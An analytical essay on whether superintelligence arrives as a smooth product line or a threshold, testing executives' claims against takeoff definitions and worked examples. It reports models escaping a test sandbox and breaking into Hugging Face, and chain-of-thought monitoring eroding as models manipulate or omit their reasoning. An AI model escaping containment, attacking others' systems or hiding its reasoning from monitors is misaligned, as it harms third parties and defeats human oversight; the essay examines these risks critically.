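# Superintelligence as the next computing product or as a threshold: the two framings and the evidence for each

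## What do "continuous" and "threshold" mean here?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Some people who expect it see it as the next in a line of computing products, arriving in steps that people can adapt to. Others see it as a threshold, a level of capability beyond which progress or its consequences would change abruptly.

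Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, expressed the product framing in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that exponential progress looks vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back, "but it's one smooth curve". *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in a personal capacity, expresses the threshold framing. It warns that companies that push AI systems towards the level where they could make later AI safe also push them towards "the threshold where they could cause a global catastrophe", and that nobody knows where either level lies.

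The two statements could both be true, because progress can be smooth and still reach a dangerous level. Much of the disagreement over "continuous" progress comes from conflating four questions: whether progress follows its earlier trend, how fast it goes, whether the chart shows what AI can do or how it affects society, and whether a smooth rise can cross an important threshold.

### The basic terms

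Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that does most cognitive work about as well as people. Definitions differ on how much work counts as "most" and on which people set the standard, so two forecasters who give different dates for AGI may not disagree about the technology.

The idea of something beyond AGI is older than the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". He supported building one, and wrote in the paper's first sentence that human survival depends on doing so early.

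The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern definition in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Neither definition comes with a test, and nobody could use them to name the day on which a system qualified. They do agree on breadth. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, made the point about breadth more exact with a scale for performance in a single domain:

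- Subhuman: worse than most humans.
- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
- Strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin.
- Optimal: no better performance is possible.

Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. "Optimal" covers games like tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player cannot beat a careful human. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence by this definition, because it excels only at chess. Someone who calls a coding tool or a medical model superintelligent may mean that it is superhuman across all cognitive work or only in one area.

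Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. He sorts takeoffs by length. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a note for the research group AI Impacts, instead defined takeoff as AI going "from being a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". Because Bostrom's definition is about capability and Kokotajlo's is about influence, takeoff could end years earlier under one than under the other.

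Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI doing the work that makes better AI, which then does that work better. It comes in degrees, and its strength matters more than whether a process counts as RSI. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives a weak example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, the company saves 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast as the last. This is technically a feedback loop, but its effect is negligible. The strong end is what Bostrom called "crossover", the point past which the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it.

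Self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion only if it is strong enough to make each round of progress come faster than the last. Altman placed the AI of 2025 early on this path, calling it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" even though the tools help people build better AI and do not rewrite their own code without them. Recursive self-improvement is therefore part of both the continuous and the threshold framings, and a speaker who announces that it has begun tells us little without adding how much of the work people still do.

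### On trend or ahead of it

In forecasting, progress is "continuous" if each new system lands about where the earlier trend would have put it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines the opposite, a discontinuity, as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation". It measures discontinuities in years, so an advance that arrives 30 years before the trend would have delivered it is a 30-year discontinuity. It classes a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large.

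In the group's own example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the invention came 95 years early.

That calculation depends on two choices, the first of which is the cutoff. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses computer chess as an illustration and counts a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. A jump of that size would be too small for the list in the historical investigation, which starts at ten years.

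The other choice is the shape of the trend, which can change the answer enormously. AI Impacts put the SS Great Eastern, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, around 400 years ahead of its time if one expects exponential growth in ship size, with Royal Navy battleships as the yardstick. If one instead fits a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, the same ship was 11 or 13 years early. Similarly, a forecaster who fits a hyperbola to past AI progress can correctly describe nearly vertical progress as on trend.

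### A worked example

Debates about AI progress often use a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The numbers here are round ones for illustration.

Suppose the best model today has a time horizon of 12 hours, and the horizon doubles every 4 months. Then the trend after *t* months is

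horizon = 12 × 2^(t/4) hours.

The trend reaches 24 hours four months from now. If a model reaches 24 hours on that date, it is on trend and progress is continuous.

Suppose instead that the model released on that date reaches 96 hours. Going from 12 to 96 takes three doublings (12 to 24, 24 to 48, 48 to 96), which would take 12 months at the old rate. The developers have made 12 months of progress in 4, so the size of the discontinuity is the 8 months by which the model is ahead of trend.

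Eight months is far less than the Great Eastern's 400 years, and AI Impacts' cutoff would exclude it, but the model is still four times as capable, by this measure, as the trend implied. Years are a poor unit for a field that moves this fast. To count as even a moderate jump, a model would have to arrive ten years early, which is 30 doublings above trend. A model released four months from now would need a horizon of about 26 billion hours, or some 13 million working years. The argument for a threshold doesn't require a jump anywhere near that large. A comparison between AI and the historical jumps should therefore consider how far each invention overshot its trend as well as how many years early it came.

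The on-trend path deserves as much attention as the jump. With no surprise at all, 12 hours becomes 24, then 48, then 96 by the end of the year. That is an eightfold rise. After two years the horizon is 768 hours, around 19 working weeks, and after three it is 6,144 hours, roughly three working years. A system that began by handling a day and a half of skilled work would end by handling a project of the length of a doctorate, and every model along the way would have landed where the chart said it would. (This assumes that the trend holds, which is a separate matter.)

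Continuous progress can still be fast. In the example, a 96-hour model arrives at month 12 if progress is continuous and at month 4 if there is a threshold, so continuity gives eight months of warning.

The jump-or-no-jump test handles one case badly. Suppose nobody makes a surprising model, but the doubling time falls from four months to two. With a release every month, each model arrives only one month earlier than the old rate would predict from the previous model, so no single release looks dramatic. By month 12, though, the horizon is 768 hours, where the old trend gave 96. This bend in the curve has had the same effect as a jump. An intelligence explosion would be a series of such bends. Jumps and bends can also occur together. AI Impacts found that the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet of 1956, beat the airspeed trend by 19 years, and that the annual gain in record speed then rose from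 16 to 129 miles per hour.

### How fast is "slow"?

People confuse "continuous" with "gradual" often enough that the confusion has itself become a subject of dispute. OpenAI has described the path to AGI as continuous and treats this as a reason for confidence in iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each. A MIRI author objected that a predictable trend is no comfort if it leads to something wild.

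The word "slow" has caused as much trouble. Kokotajlo noted that people who talk about takeoff rarely say what would count as one. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a test that anyone with economic statistics could apply. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A slow takeoff would also have an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. If the one-year doubling comes before any four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast.

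Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has lately grown at around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic growth in history, and growth would then accelerate further. Under Bostrom's classification, the same events would probably count as a moderate takeoff, since they would take years rather than decades. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre whose textbook treats speed and continuity as separate topics, cautions in a note to its chart of the two takeoffs that "slow" only means slower than "fast".

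A comment in *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, shows where the dividing line falls in a very simple economy. In this economy, AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output is set at 1, and AI output triples every year.

- When AI output also reaches 1, the total is 2. A year later AI output is 3 and the total is 4. That is the first one-year doubling.
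- Four years before it began, AI output was 1/81, next to nothing, and the total was about 1.01. The total then rose from 1.01 to 2 over four years. Add ordinary growth in human output and it has more than doubled.

The four-year doubling only just comes first, so tripling is about the borderline. If AI output instead grows fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only a third of human output. Total output is then 1.33, up from about 1 four years earlier. Ordinary growth in human output would not raise that increase to a doubling, so the takeoff is fast. Few people living through either a slow or a fast takeoff would find the difference in growth rate reassuring. The commenter, writing as the 2018 proposal's author, put the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at 40–50%, up from 30% when the proposal appeared.

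Kokotajlo applied the test to estimates of world output since prehistory and found two apparent precedents for a fast takeoff, both very old. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled within any 4,000-year period. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, though records from that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify.

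### What AI can do and what it does to the world

Christiano's test measures an effect on society, while the time horizon measures a capability, and either can rise faster than the other. A model may be able to do a hospital's paperwork long before hospitals let it, because of law, habit or old software. In the meantime, capability rises while economic output barely changes. If the rule that kept AI out is then lifted, years of capability gains reach the economy at once, and output would jump without a jump in capability.

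Measuring world output also misses some of the outcomes that worry people most. If growth stays ordinary until an AI system escapes human control and does irreparable harm, neither the four-year doubling nor the one-year doubling ever happens, and the test gives no result. Someone who forecasts that outcome and someone who forecasts a smooth economic boom could agree on every growth figure until the harm occurs.

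A smooth rise can also produce an abrupt effect without any barrier falling away, because a use has a minimum requirement. On the example's on-trend path, the best model has a time horizon of 48 hours at month 8 and 96 hours at month 12. If the clients of some trade will hire an AI system only when its time horizon exceeds 80 hours, the length of a typical project, none will hire the month 8 model, but all of them may hire the month 12 model. Demand could go from nothing to the whole trade between two releases that were both exactly on trend.

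This does not yet give a threshold for society, because trades have different requirements. If one needs 20 hours, another 80 and a third 500, AI takes them over one after another, and the overall change is gradual. It would be abrupt only if many uses had roughly the same requirement, or if one use were so consequential that meeting its requirement was enough. Two candidates for such a use are AI research and defeating people who try to correct or shut down a system. The more careful versions of the threshold framing are claims about one of these two capabilities, so a straight line on a chart of general progress does not refute them. However, the possibility of a threshold does not show that one exists or is close.

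A contrast between "smooth" and "sudden" therefore hides at least the following positions.

| Position | What happens to capability | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous and slow | Follows a shallow trend | Bostrom's slow takeoff, over decades or centuries |
| Continuous and fast | Follows a steep trend | 12 hours to 96 hours in a year, with no surprises |
| Accelerating without a jump | Each model lands near the last, but doublings come sooner and sooner | An intelligence explosion with no single breakthrough |
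| Smooth in capability, abrupt in effect | Follows its trend past a minimum requirement | No client hires the 48-hour model, and every client may hire the 96-hour one |
| Abrupt in capability, gradual in effect | Leaps ahead of trend in one step | A 96-hour model at month 4, which firms take years to adopt |
| Abrupt in both | Leaps ahead of trend in one step | One advance carries AI far past human level, and institutions have no time to respond |

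## How do industry leaders present superintelligence as a product?

Executives who present superintelligence as a product describe it in terms that make a threshold seem unlikely or unimportant, though few argue that no threshold exists. Their statements since mid-2025 take four forms. Some describe smooth progress toward superintelligence that is already under way. Some place it in a line of earlier devices, and some describe it as a tool that serves its user. Others apply the word to systems that companies already sell. Different evidence would count against each claim.

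### The smooth curve

*The Gentle Singularity*, which Altman published in June 2025, argues that people quickly get used to advances in AI. They were amazed that it could write a beautiful paragraph, he writes, but soon wondered when it would write a novel. He expects this pattern to continue, so that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes" and the future feels "impressive but manageable". He predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that the world will get rich so quickly that it can consider policies it never could before. He cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, because people found new things to do and want after it.

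The essay claims that capability grows exponentially and that people will adapt, as they have so far. Much of the comfort it offers comes from a property of every exponential. If capability doubles each year, it will be 1,024 times today's level in ten years and was 1/1,024 of today's level ten years ago, and the same ratios will hold when measured from next year. Altman is therefore right that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. But it would also look that way the year before a catastrophe, so the calm of the last five years is weak evidence about the next five.

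The sum also assumes that the doubling time stays the same, and Altman gives a reason to think it won't. He says that perhaps nothing about advanced AI is as significant as its use in speeding up AI research. If researchers could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", he writes, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. Those are speed-ups of 10 and 120 times. Altman asks readers to compare how near-AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years actually felt. At the faster rates, five years of research would take six months or about 15 days. Capability might rise by less than these figures suggest, since chips still have to be made and experiments take time to run. Even so, people had years to get used to the earlier advances, and Altman does not explain how they would get used to the next ones in weeks.

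Altman imagines robots that build more robots, and a world that solves high-energy physics one year and begins colonising space the next. He writes that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, because people will still love their families and swim in lakes. In the next paragraph, he says the decade will probably be wildly different from any earlier time in other very important ways. The two claims are compatible, but together they are consistent with almost any outcome.

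Altman's safety plan also treats superintelligence differently from an ordinary product such as a phone, which a company can ship with faults and repair later. He wants to solve the alignment problem first, which means making sure that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. Only then should companies make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preferences. Companies released these feeds gradually, to enormous numbers of users, and the feeds still had this fault when he wrote.

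A model far above the earlier trend would be evidence against the smooth curve, as would a lasting fall in the doubling time. Even without either, the claim about adaptation could fail if a system that was on trend did irreversible harm. Altman also predicted that systems that find novel insights would arrive in 2026 and that robots that do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. These predictions test his timing but not which framing is right, because someone who expects a threshold could predict the same milestones for the same years.

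### "In the singularity"

Thirteen months later, Altman went further, saying on the Relentless podcast in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity" and calling the prospect "hugely positive". In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasts his use of the word with that of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose 2005 book helped to popularise it. Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level around 2029, and people and computers to merge around 2045. His singularity is an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress, whereas Altman's begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that this lets people treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived, and on that reading no development would show that it hadn't.

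Other industry leaders have also spoken of the singularity. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that humanity stood at the "foothills of the singularity", and Elon Musk has said that it is here. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* collects these statements with replies from critics. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has long criticised the industry's claims, replied that "none of them has actually defined what they mean". He argued that the singularity has not come if it means an age of abundance, or if it means technological growth beyond human control, since people can still switch the systems off. He added that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI end up quietly rehiring people.

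Marcus's complaint about definitions is stronger than his evidence from rehiring. An employer may rehire staff because the AI is poor or because the firm has not learned to use it, and only the first reason would be evidence about the AI's capability. The complaint about definitions applies to Hassabis as much as to Altman, because Hassabis's term "foothills" implies a larger stage ahead without defining where the current one ends.

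*Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) takes its definition of the singularity from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1993, Vinge described a point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself so rapidly that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Riemer and Peter, who both work at the University of Sydney, argue that current AI systems meet neither condition.

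Riemer and Peter base their case against self-improvement on how companies train language models. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, which then stay fixed while people use it. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter point out that the models were unchanged afterwards, and that making them smarter would take another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of specialist chips.

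This refutes the claim that a running model is rewriting itself. It does not refute Altman's 2025 account of a loop in which tools help people build better AI, because a model can stay unchanged while its work improves its successor. Riemer and Peter accept that models generate training data and write code for the software around them, but they count this as engineering that people start and direct. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the work people still do, which Altman has not quantified in either statement.

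Riemer and Peter also object to the word "surpass", which assumes that people and machines are climbing "a single ladder". They think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent, because AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fails at some things any child can do. The objection works well against Altman's remark that ChatGPT is in some sense "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived". He supports the claim by citing the hundreds of millions of people who rely on ChatGPT, but that number measures its reach, not its ability.

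The objection that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale is weaker against the idea of superintelligence, because Yudkowsky's definition compares AI with people separately in each domain. A system that did better than people in every domain would be ahead however anyone weighted the domains. Riemer and Peter show that today's AI is nowhere near doing that. They also argue that human intelligence is inseparable from having a body with needs. This is a reason to think that AI will differ from us, but a very different mind could still be better at every task.

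Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group offered Quiroz-Gutierrez a more usable test. He said that in a singularity, an AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself, as well as escape its sandbox and get out of control. In the Hugging Face incident, the models were still trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Under Jackson's test, Altman's claim is definite enough to evaluate, but it is false.

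Nick Bostrom's comment on the same question is harder for Altman to answer. Someone who falls into a large black hole crosses its event horizon, the boundary of no return, without noticing. The Week reports that Bostrom used this to explain why people may be unable to tell when they have entered a singularity. He sees "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current AI, although it cannot yet learn continually, and he compares it to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. Altman's essay opens with the same event horizon image: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." If the image is right, life feels equally normal just before and just after the boundary, so Altman cannot use that normality as evidence that the crossing is gentle.

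### The next device

*Personal Superintelligence*, a letter Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg signed on 30 July 2025, describes the coming period as in some ways a new era and in others "just a continuation of historical trends". Zuckerberg writes that 90% of people farmed to survive two hundred years ago, and that technology then freed most of them for science, culture and relationships. He expects superintelligence to free people further. If trends continue, he says, people will spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting. He predicts that glasses that can see and hear what their wearer sees and hears will "become our primary computing devices".

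This is the most literal version of the product framing, because it puts superintelligence inside the successor to the phone. Meta also forecast a successor in 2021, when the company, then called Facebook, renamed itself after the metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds. Whether a new device succeeds has little to do with whether superintelligence arrives. Glasses could sell in the hundreds of millions even if AI stalled, and a superintelligence could arrive in a data centre while everyone still carried a phone. Sales figures would therefore test Zuckerberg's view of the next device, but not the larger claim about superintelligence.

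His farming example is a better argument, because it shows that societies have absorbed an enormous change in the work people do. But that change took about 200 years, so a farmer's grandchildren could move to a town and train for another trade. Meta's July 2025 letter calls the rest of this decade, then about five years, "the decisive period" for the path the technology will take. If the next change takes five years, it will fall on people who are already halfway through a career. The long history also includes no tool that did the inventing, so it cannot show what happens when one does.

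Zuckerberg's letter opens by saying that Meta has seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement is slow but undeniable. He gives no example or measurement. He also doesn't define superintelligence, so a reader cannot tell whether "now in sight" refers to a system that exceeds people at everything or to a very good assistant. If he means the first, self-improving AI would be the largest break in the trend he describes, but if he means a very good assistant, it is unclear why the next few years should be decisive.

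### A tool that serves its user

Zuckerberg uses the word "personal" in his title to distinguish Meta's plan from that of others in the industry who, he says, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, with humanity living "on a dole of its output". He objects to that approach and says Meta would instead give everyone a superintelligence that knows them deeply and helps them reach their own goals. Altman similarly describes a "brain for the world" that will be extremely personalised and easy to use. He thinks people will be limited by their supply of good ideas, and that "the idea guys", whom technical people in start-ups used to mock, will get their chance.

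In this picture, people choose the goals and the machine does the work. That describes an assistant, but it fits poorly with the standard meaning of superintelligence. Having good ideas is a cognitive skill, so a superintelligence would be better than people at that too. Altman predicted in the same essay that AI would find novel insights in 2026. People might keep the right to decide what they want even if a superintelligence had better ideas about how to get it, but neither executive explains what would protect that right.

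*Superintelligence is AI's next frontier*, an essay in the Indian business newspaper Mint, defines superintelligence as the point at which AI exceeds human-level performance "at all tasks" and asks whether people can use this power to serve humanity without risking loss of control. The question is hard under that definition because checking an AI system's work is also a task. People would have to keep control of a system that was better than they were at spotting its errors.

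The tool picture also leaves out conflicts between users. A landlord and a tenant may still disagree about rent, and a thief may still try to rob a bank, even if each has a personal superintelligence that serves its owner perfectly. Zuckerberg acknowledges "novel safety concerns" and says that Meta must be careful about what it open sources. This caution makes sense only if some capabilities are too dangerous to give to everyone, and he does not explain how that fits with bringing superintelligence to everyone.

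The tool could serve a user's short-term urges or their long-term preferences. Altman's example of misaligned AI, a feed that satisfies the first and works against the second, is the kind of product Meta built its business on. Glasses that observe the wearer all day would give a company far more information to use for either purpose. The letter promises help in becoming "the person you aspire to be" but does not discuss how Meta would make money from this.

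A system that carried out its user's task in a way the user would have forbidden would be evidence against the view of AI as a tool. The Hugging Face break-in comes close. OpenAI had set its models an internal security test, and according to Riemer and Peter, the models solved it by finding loopholes, including one in their own sandbox. Riemer and Peter blame OpenAI's security and reject the idea of an AI "going rogue" because, they argue, the models had no goals of their own. They may be right, and in that sense the models would still be tools. But the models failed to serve their user, because OpenAI did not want them to attack another company.

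### Superintelligence, one task at a time

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, uses the word "superintelligence" for systems that already exist rather than for a future one. 杨 (2026), in *黄仁勋再谈AI危险论*, published an edited Chinese transcript of his appearance at the All-In Summit on 14 September 2026. Asked whether AI had reached human-level intelligence, Huang said that it had, and that it was already superintelligent in certain fields. His main example was the self-driving car, which he considered superintelligent at driving if it drives better than people do. He put the accident rate of such systems at a tenth of the human rate. According to another Chinese account, 龙's *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”*, he added that nobody needs the car to make an omelette. He also named protein synthesis and virtual screening, the use of computers to search for promising drug molecules.

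Huang's usage differs from Bostrom's, which requires breadth, as the omelette example shows. The Vietnamese site Kiến Thức reported the same remarks and noted that they depart from the common understanding of the term. On Yudkowsky's scale, Huang is describing superhuman performance in single domains, which chess programs achieved decades ago. A safety study could check his claims about driving and proteins one by one, but even if they were all true, they would not be evidence about whether general superintelligence is near or dangerous. The risk is that people who hear that superintelligence has arrived in the form of a careful driver may conclude that the warnings about it were unfounded.

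Huang has treated AGI in much the same way. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied, and said that AGI had been achieved. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that Huang qualified this by noting that Fridman had said a billion and "you didn't say forever", so an app that became a brief craze would count. He also put the odds that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia at zero. Huang's own example therefore describes AI that falls well short of most definitions of AGI, because it cannot do what Nvidia's staff do.

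In September Huang again declared that AGI had arrived, this time in a post about OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web (2026) called the post the least hedged such statement yet from a chief executive of his standing, and reported it alongside two scores from ARC Prize, which runs a well-known benchmark for general reasoning. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, the software through which a model receives and works on its tasks, and 62.7% with the standard one. TechSpot (2026) wrote that both times Huang sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips.

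### Self-improvement as ordinary engineering

Huang's treatment of recursive self-improvement deserves more attention than his definitions, because he makes an argument about how the process works. In the transcript that 杨 published, he calls the term a fashionable new label for a combination of methods that already exist:

- giving a model useful context and a stock of skills;
- having it reflect on its own answers;
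- reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results;
- synthetic data, which AI generates for later training;
- LoRA, a cheap way to adjust a model without retraining all of it.

Together, he says, these let a system gather experience as it works, which developers can later use to train the underlying model. Nearly every company uses some of them. A company still has to evaluate and retest a product before releasing it, although the name makes the process sound uncontrollable. Self-improvement can therefore take place inside the laboratory without the company releasing unchecked products.

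Huang is probably right that the methods are familiar, but combining them may not be harmless. The loop in the Google search example was harmless because it was weak. A loop of equally familiar methods would be an intelligence explosion if each round took half as long as the one before. Huang could support his view with figures on how much each generation of models speeds up the development of the next, but a steady rise in those figures would count against it.

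His safeguard has a more immediate weakness: it operates at the point of release. The attack on Hugging Face came out of an internal evaluation, before any release check on that work could have stopped it. For incidents of this kind, Huang wants engineers to find the root cause and then build better sandboxes and monitoring. He also wants several independent evaluators to examine the laboratories, much as auditors examine a company's accounts. These measures are sensible, and people who fear a threshold ask for them too. They control a process if it gives engineers time to learn from each failure and if every failure can be repaired, and Huang assumes that both conditions hold.

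He was scathing about forecasts of doom, speaking days after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down. According to 杨, he said that people make up their probabilities of human extinction. He listed predictions that he considers failures: that AI would replace radiologists within five years, that it would write 90% of code within six to twelve months, and that GPT-2 and Llama 3, two earlier language models, were too dangerous to release. He wants someone to keep a record so that people can see who was right. That is a good suggestion, but his list mixes different kinds of error. A forecast about code can miss its date and still be right about the direction, and forecasts about radiologists are weak evidence about whether anyone can control a much more capable system.

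Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that Huang himself told CBS News there was a 0% chance that AI would end the world by 2030. If nobody has a scientific basis for estimating the probability of extinction, Huang has none for saying it is zero. The claim is also narrower than it sounds, since most people who worry about superintelligence do not think the danger would end in 2030. In the same interview, Huang said that the industry should go as fast as it can. Dina contrasts this with Huang's earlier advice that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. In giving that advice, Huang conceded that a company could lose control, which is the main concern of the threshold framing.

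Nvidia sells the chips that most of the industry runs on, and Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that Huang can sell more of them if AI grows and governments restrict it less. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist. Huang has made a similar accusation, that AI fears are meant to drum up cybersecurity business. These motives are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't determine whether the claims are true. Huang's argument about feedback loops, for example, is incomplete regardless of his stake in Nvidia.

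### "Super intelligence" as the official word for AI

During the summit, President Donald Trump phoned Huang on stage. According to 龙, Trump called the fear of AI a hoax and data centres the oil of the next 20 to 25 years. Reports disagree about Huang's response. Dina writes that Huang did not adopt the word "hoax", while 龙 writes that he praised Trump after the call for seeing through it.

Two weeks later, Trump took the redefinition of superintelligence further than Huang had. On 29 September 2026 he signed an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). As recently as June, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* used "Artificial Intelligence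 (AI)" for the technology in which it says the United States leads the world.

Officials now use the new term for whatever they used to call AI, so a system doesn't have to beat people at anything to qualify, as it did under Huang's usage. On the same day, the government launched America.gov, a website that will use "Super Intelligence" to help people find public information and services, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump said he made the change because the new term better reflects what the technology can do, and because "super" is "the best word of all". If he meant this as a claim about capability, it is wrong for any system that people still outperform at many tasks. Hindustan Times' *‘President of the Unites States’* gave the field's usual meaning of the term directly after Trump's announcement.

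The order came with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Parts of the accord use the language of consumer products. In the passages IANS quotes, each company accepts responsibility for developing its technology safely and in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". The companies also promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. All of these commitments apply to the frontier models they already develop and deploy.

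One of the promised controls is meant to ensure that models do not hack into technical systems in unintended ways. Its inclusion shows that the signatories see risks in current models that ordinary software, such as a word processor, doesn't pose. Trump also departed from the product framing at the signing, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and predicting that there would probably be no second place. Markets for computers and phones have always had room for a second place. His prediction would hold only if superintelligence were a threshold, meaning that the first to reach it would gain an advantage that the others could never make up.

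The new name makes it harder to write rules about such a level. If a federal document calls a benefits chatbot "super intelligence", the term no longer refers only to the kind of system Bostrom defined. A law or treaty about such systems would have to list the capabilities it covers.

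## When do the same companies speak of a threshold?

In November 2025, five months after Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI used both framings in one post, *AI progress and recommendations*. The company wrote that computers had passed the popular version of the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and that daily life had hardly changed. It expected life to keep feeling "surprisingly constant" and compared access to advanced AI with access to electricity and clean water. It also called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it nears recursive self-improvement.

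OpenAI proposed a different policy for each framing. If AI is a "normal technology", OpenAI expected society to have time to adapt and conventional policy to work, so it wanted few new rules for today's systems and certainly not a "50-state patchwork". If superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt, OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much, and expected to work closely with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries. Neither policy gives state legislatures much of a role. The post may well express honest uncertainty, but the rules OpenAI proposed in it would suit the company under either framing.

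Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also combined the framings, making two compatible claims in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Lockwood quotes him describing both "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" and a feedback loop that might be only one or two years from the point where AI autonomously builds its successor.

### Warnings in essays and posts

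By September 2026 the warnings had become more specific. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that internal results led him to strongly expect that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expects the systems of the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as those since 2023 and to increasingly drive their own development.

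Pachocki thinks of AI capability as fairly continuous. Over several years, he says, AI keeps getting more intelligent as developers train it on larger computers, and he sees most new algorithms as discoveries along that path. He worries that people are losing the ability to check what the systems are doing. OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other programs look for warning signs in the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers. This can work if training rewards only the result and never the steps, because the model then has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions when writing them.

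Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and newer ones can do more without writing any steps at all. Oversight weakens as capability grows, so a steady trend could take AI past the point where the remaining oversight is enough. Pachocki does not say where that point is, and he gives no measurements of the decline, so outsiders cannot tell how fast it is happening. Still, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he has little obvious reason to exaggerate the failure of the company's main safety method.

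He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". But he says that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. The third of the three priorities he lists for OpenAI is to give everyone "a personal AGI".

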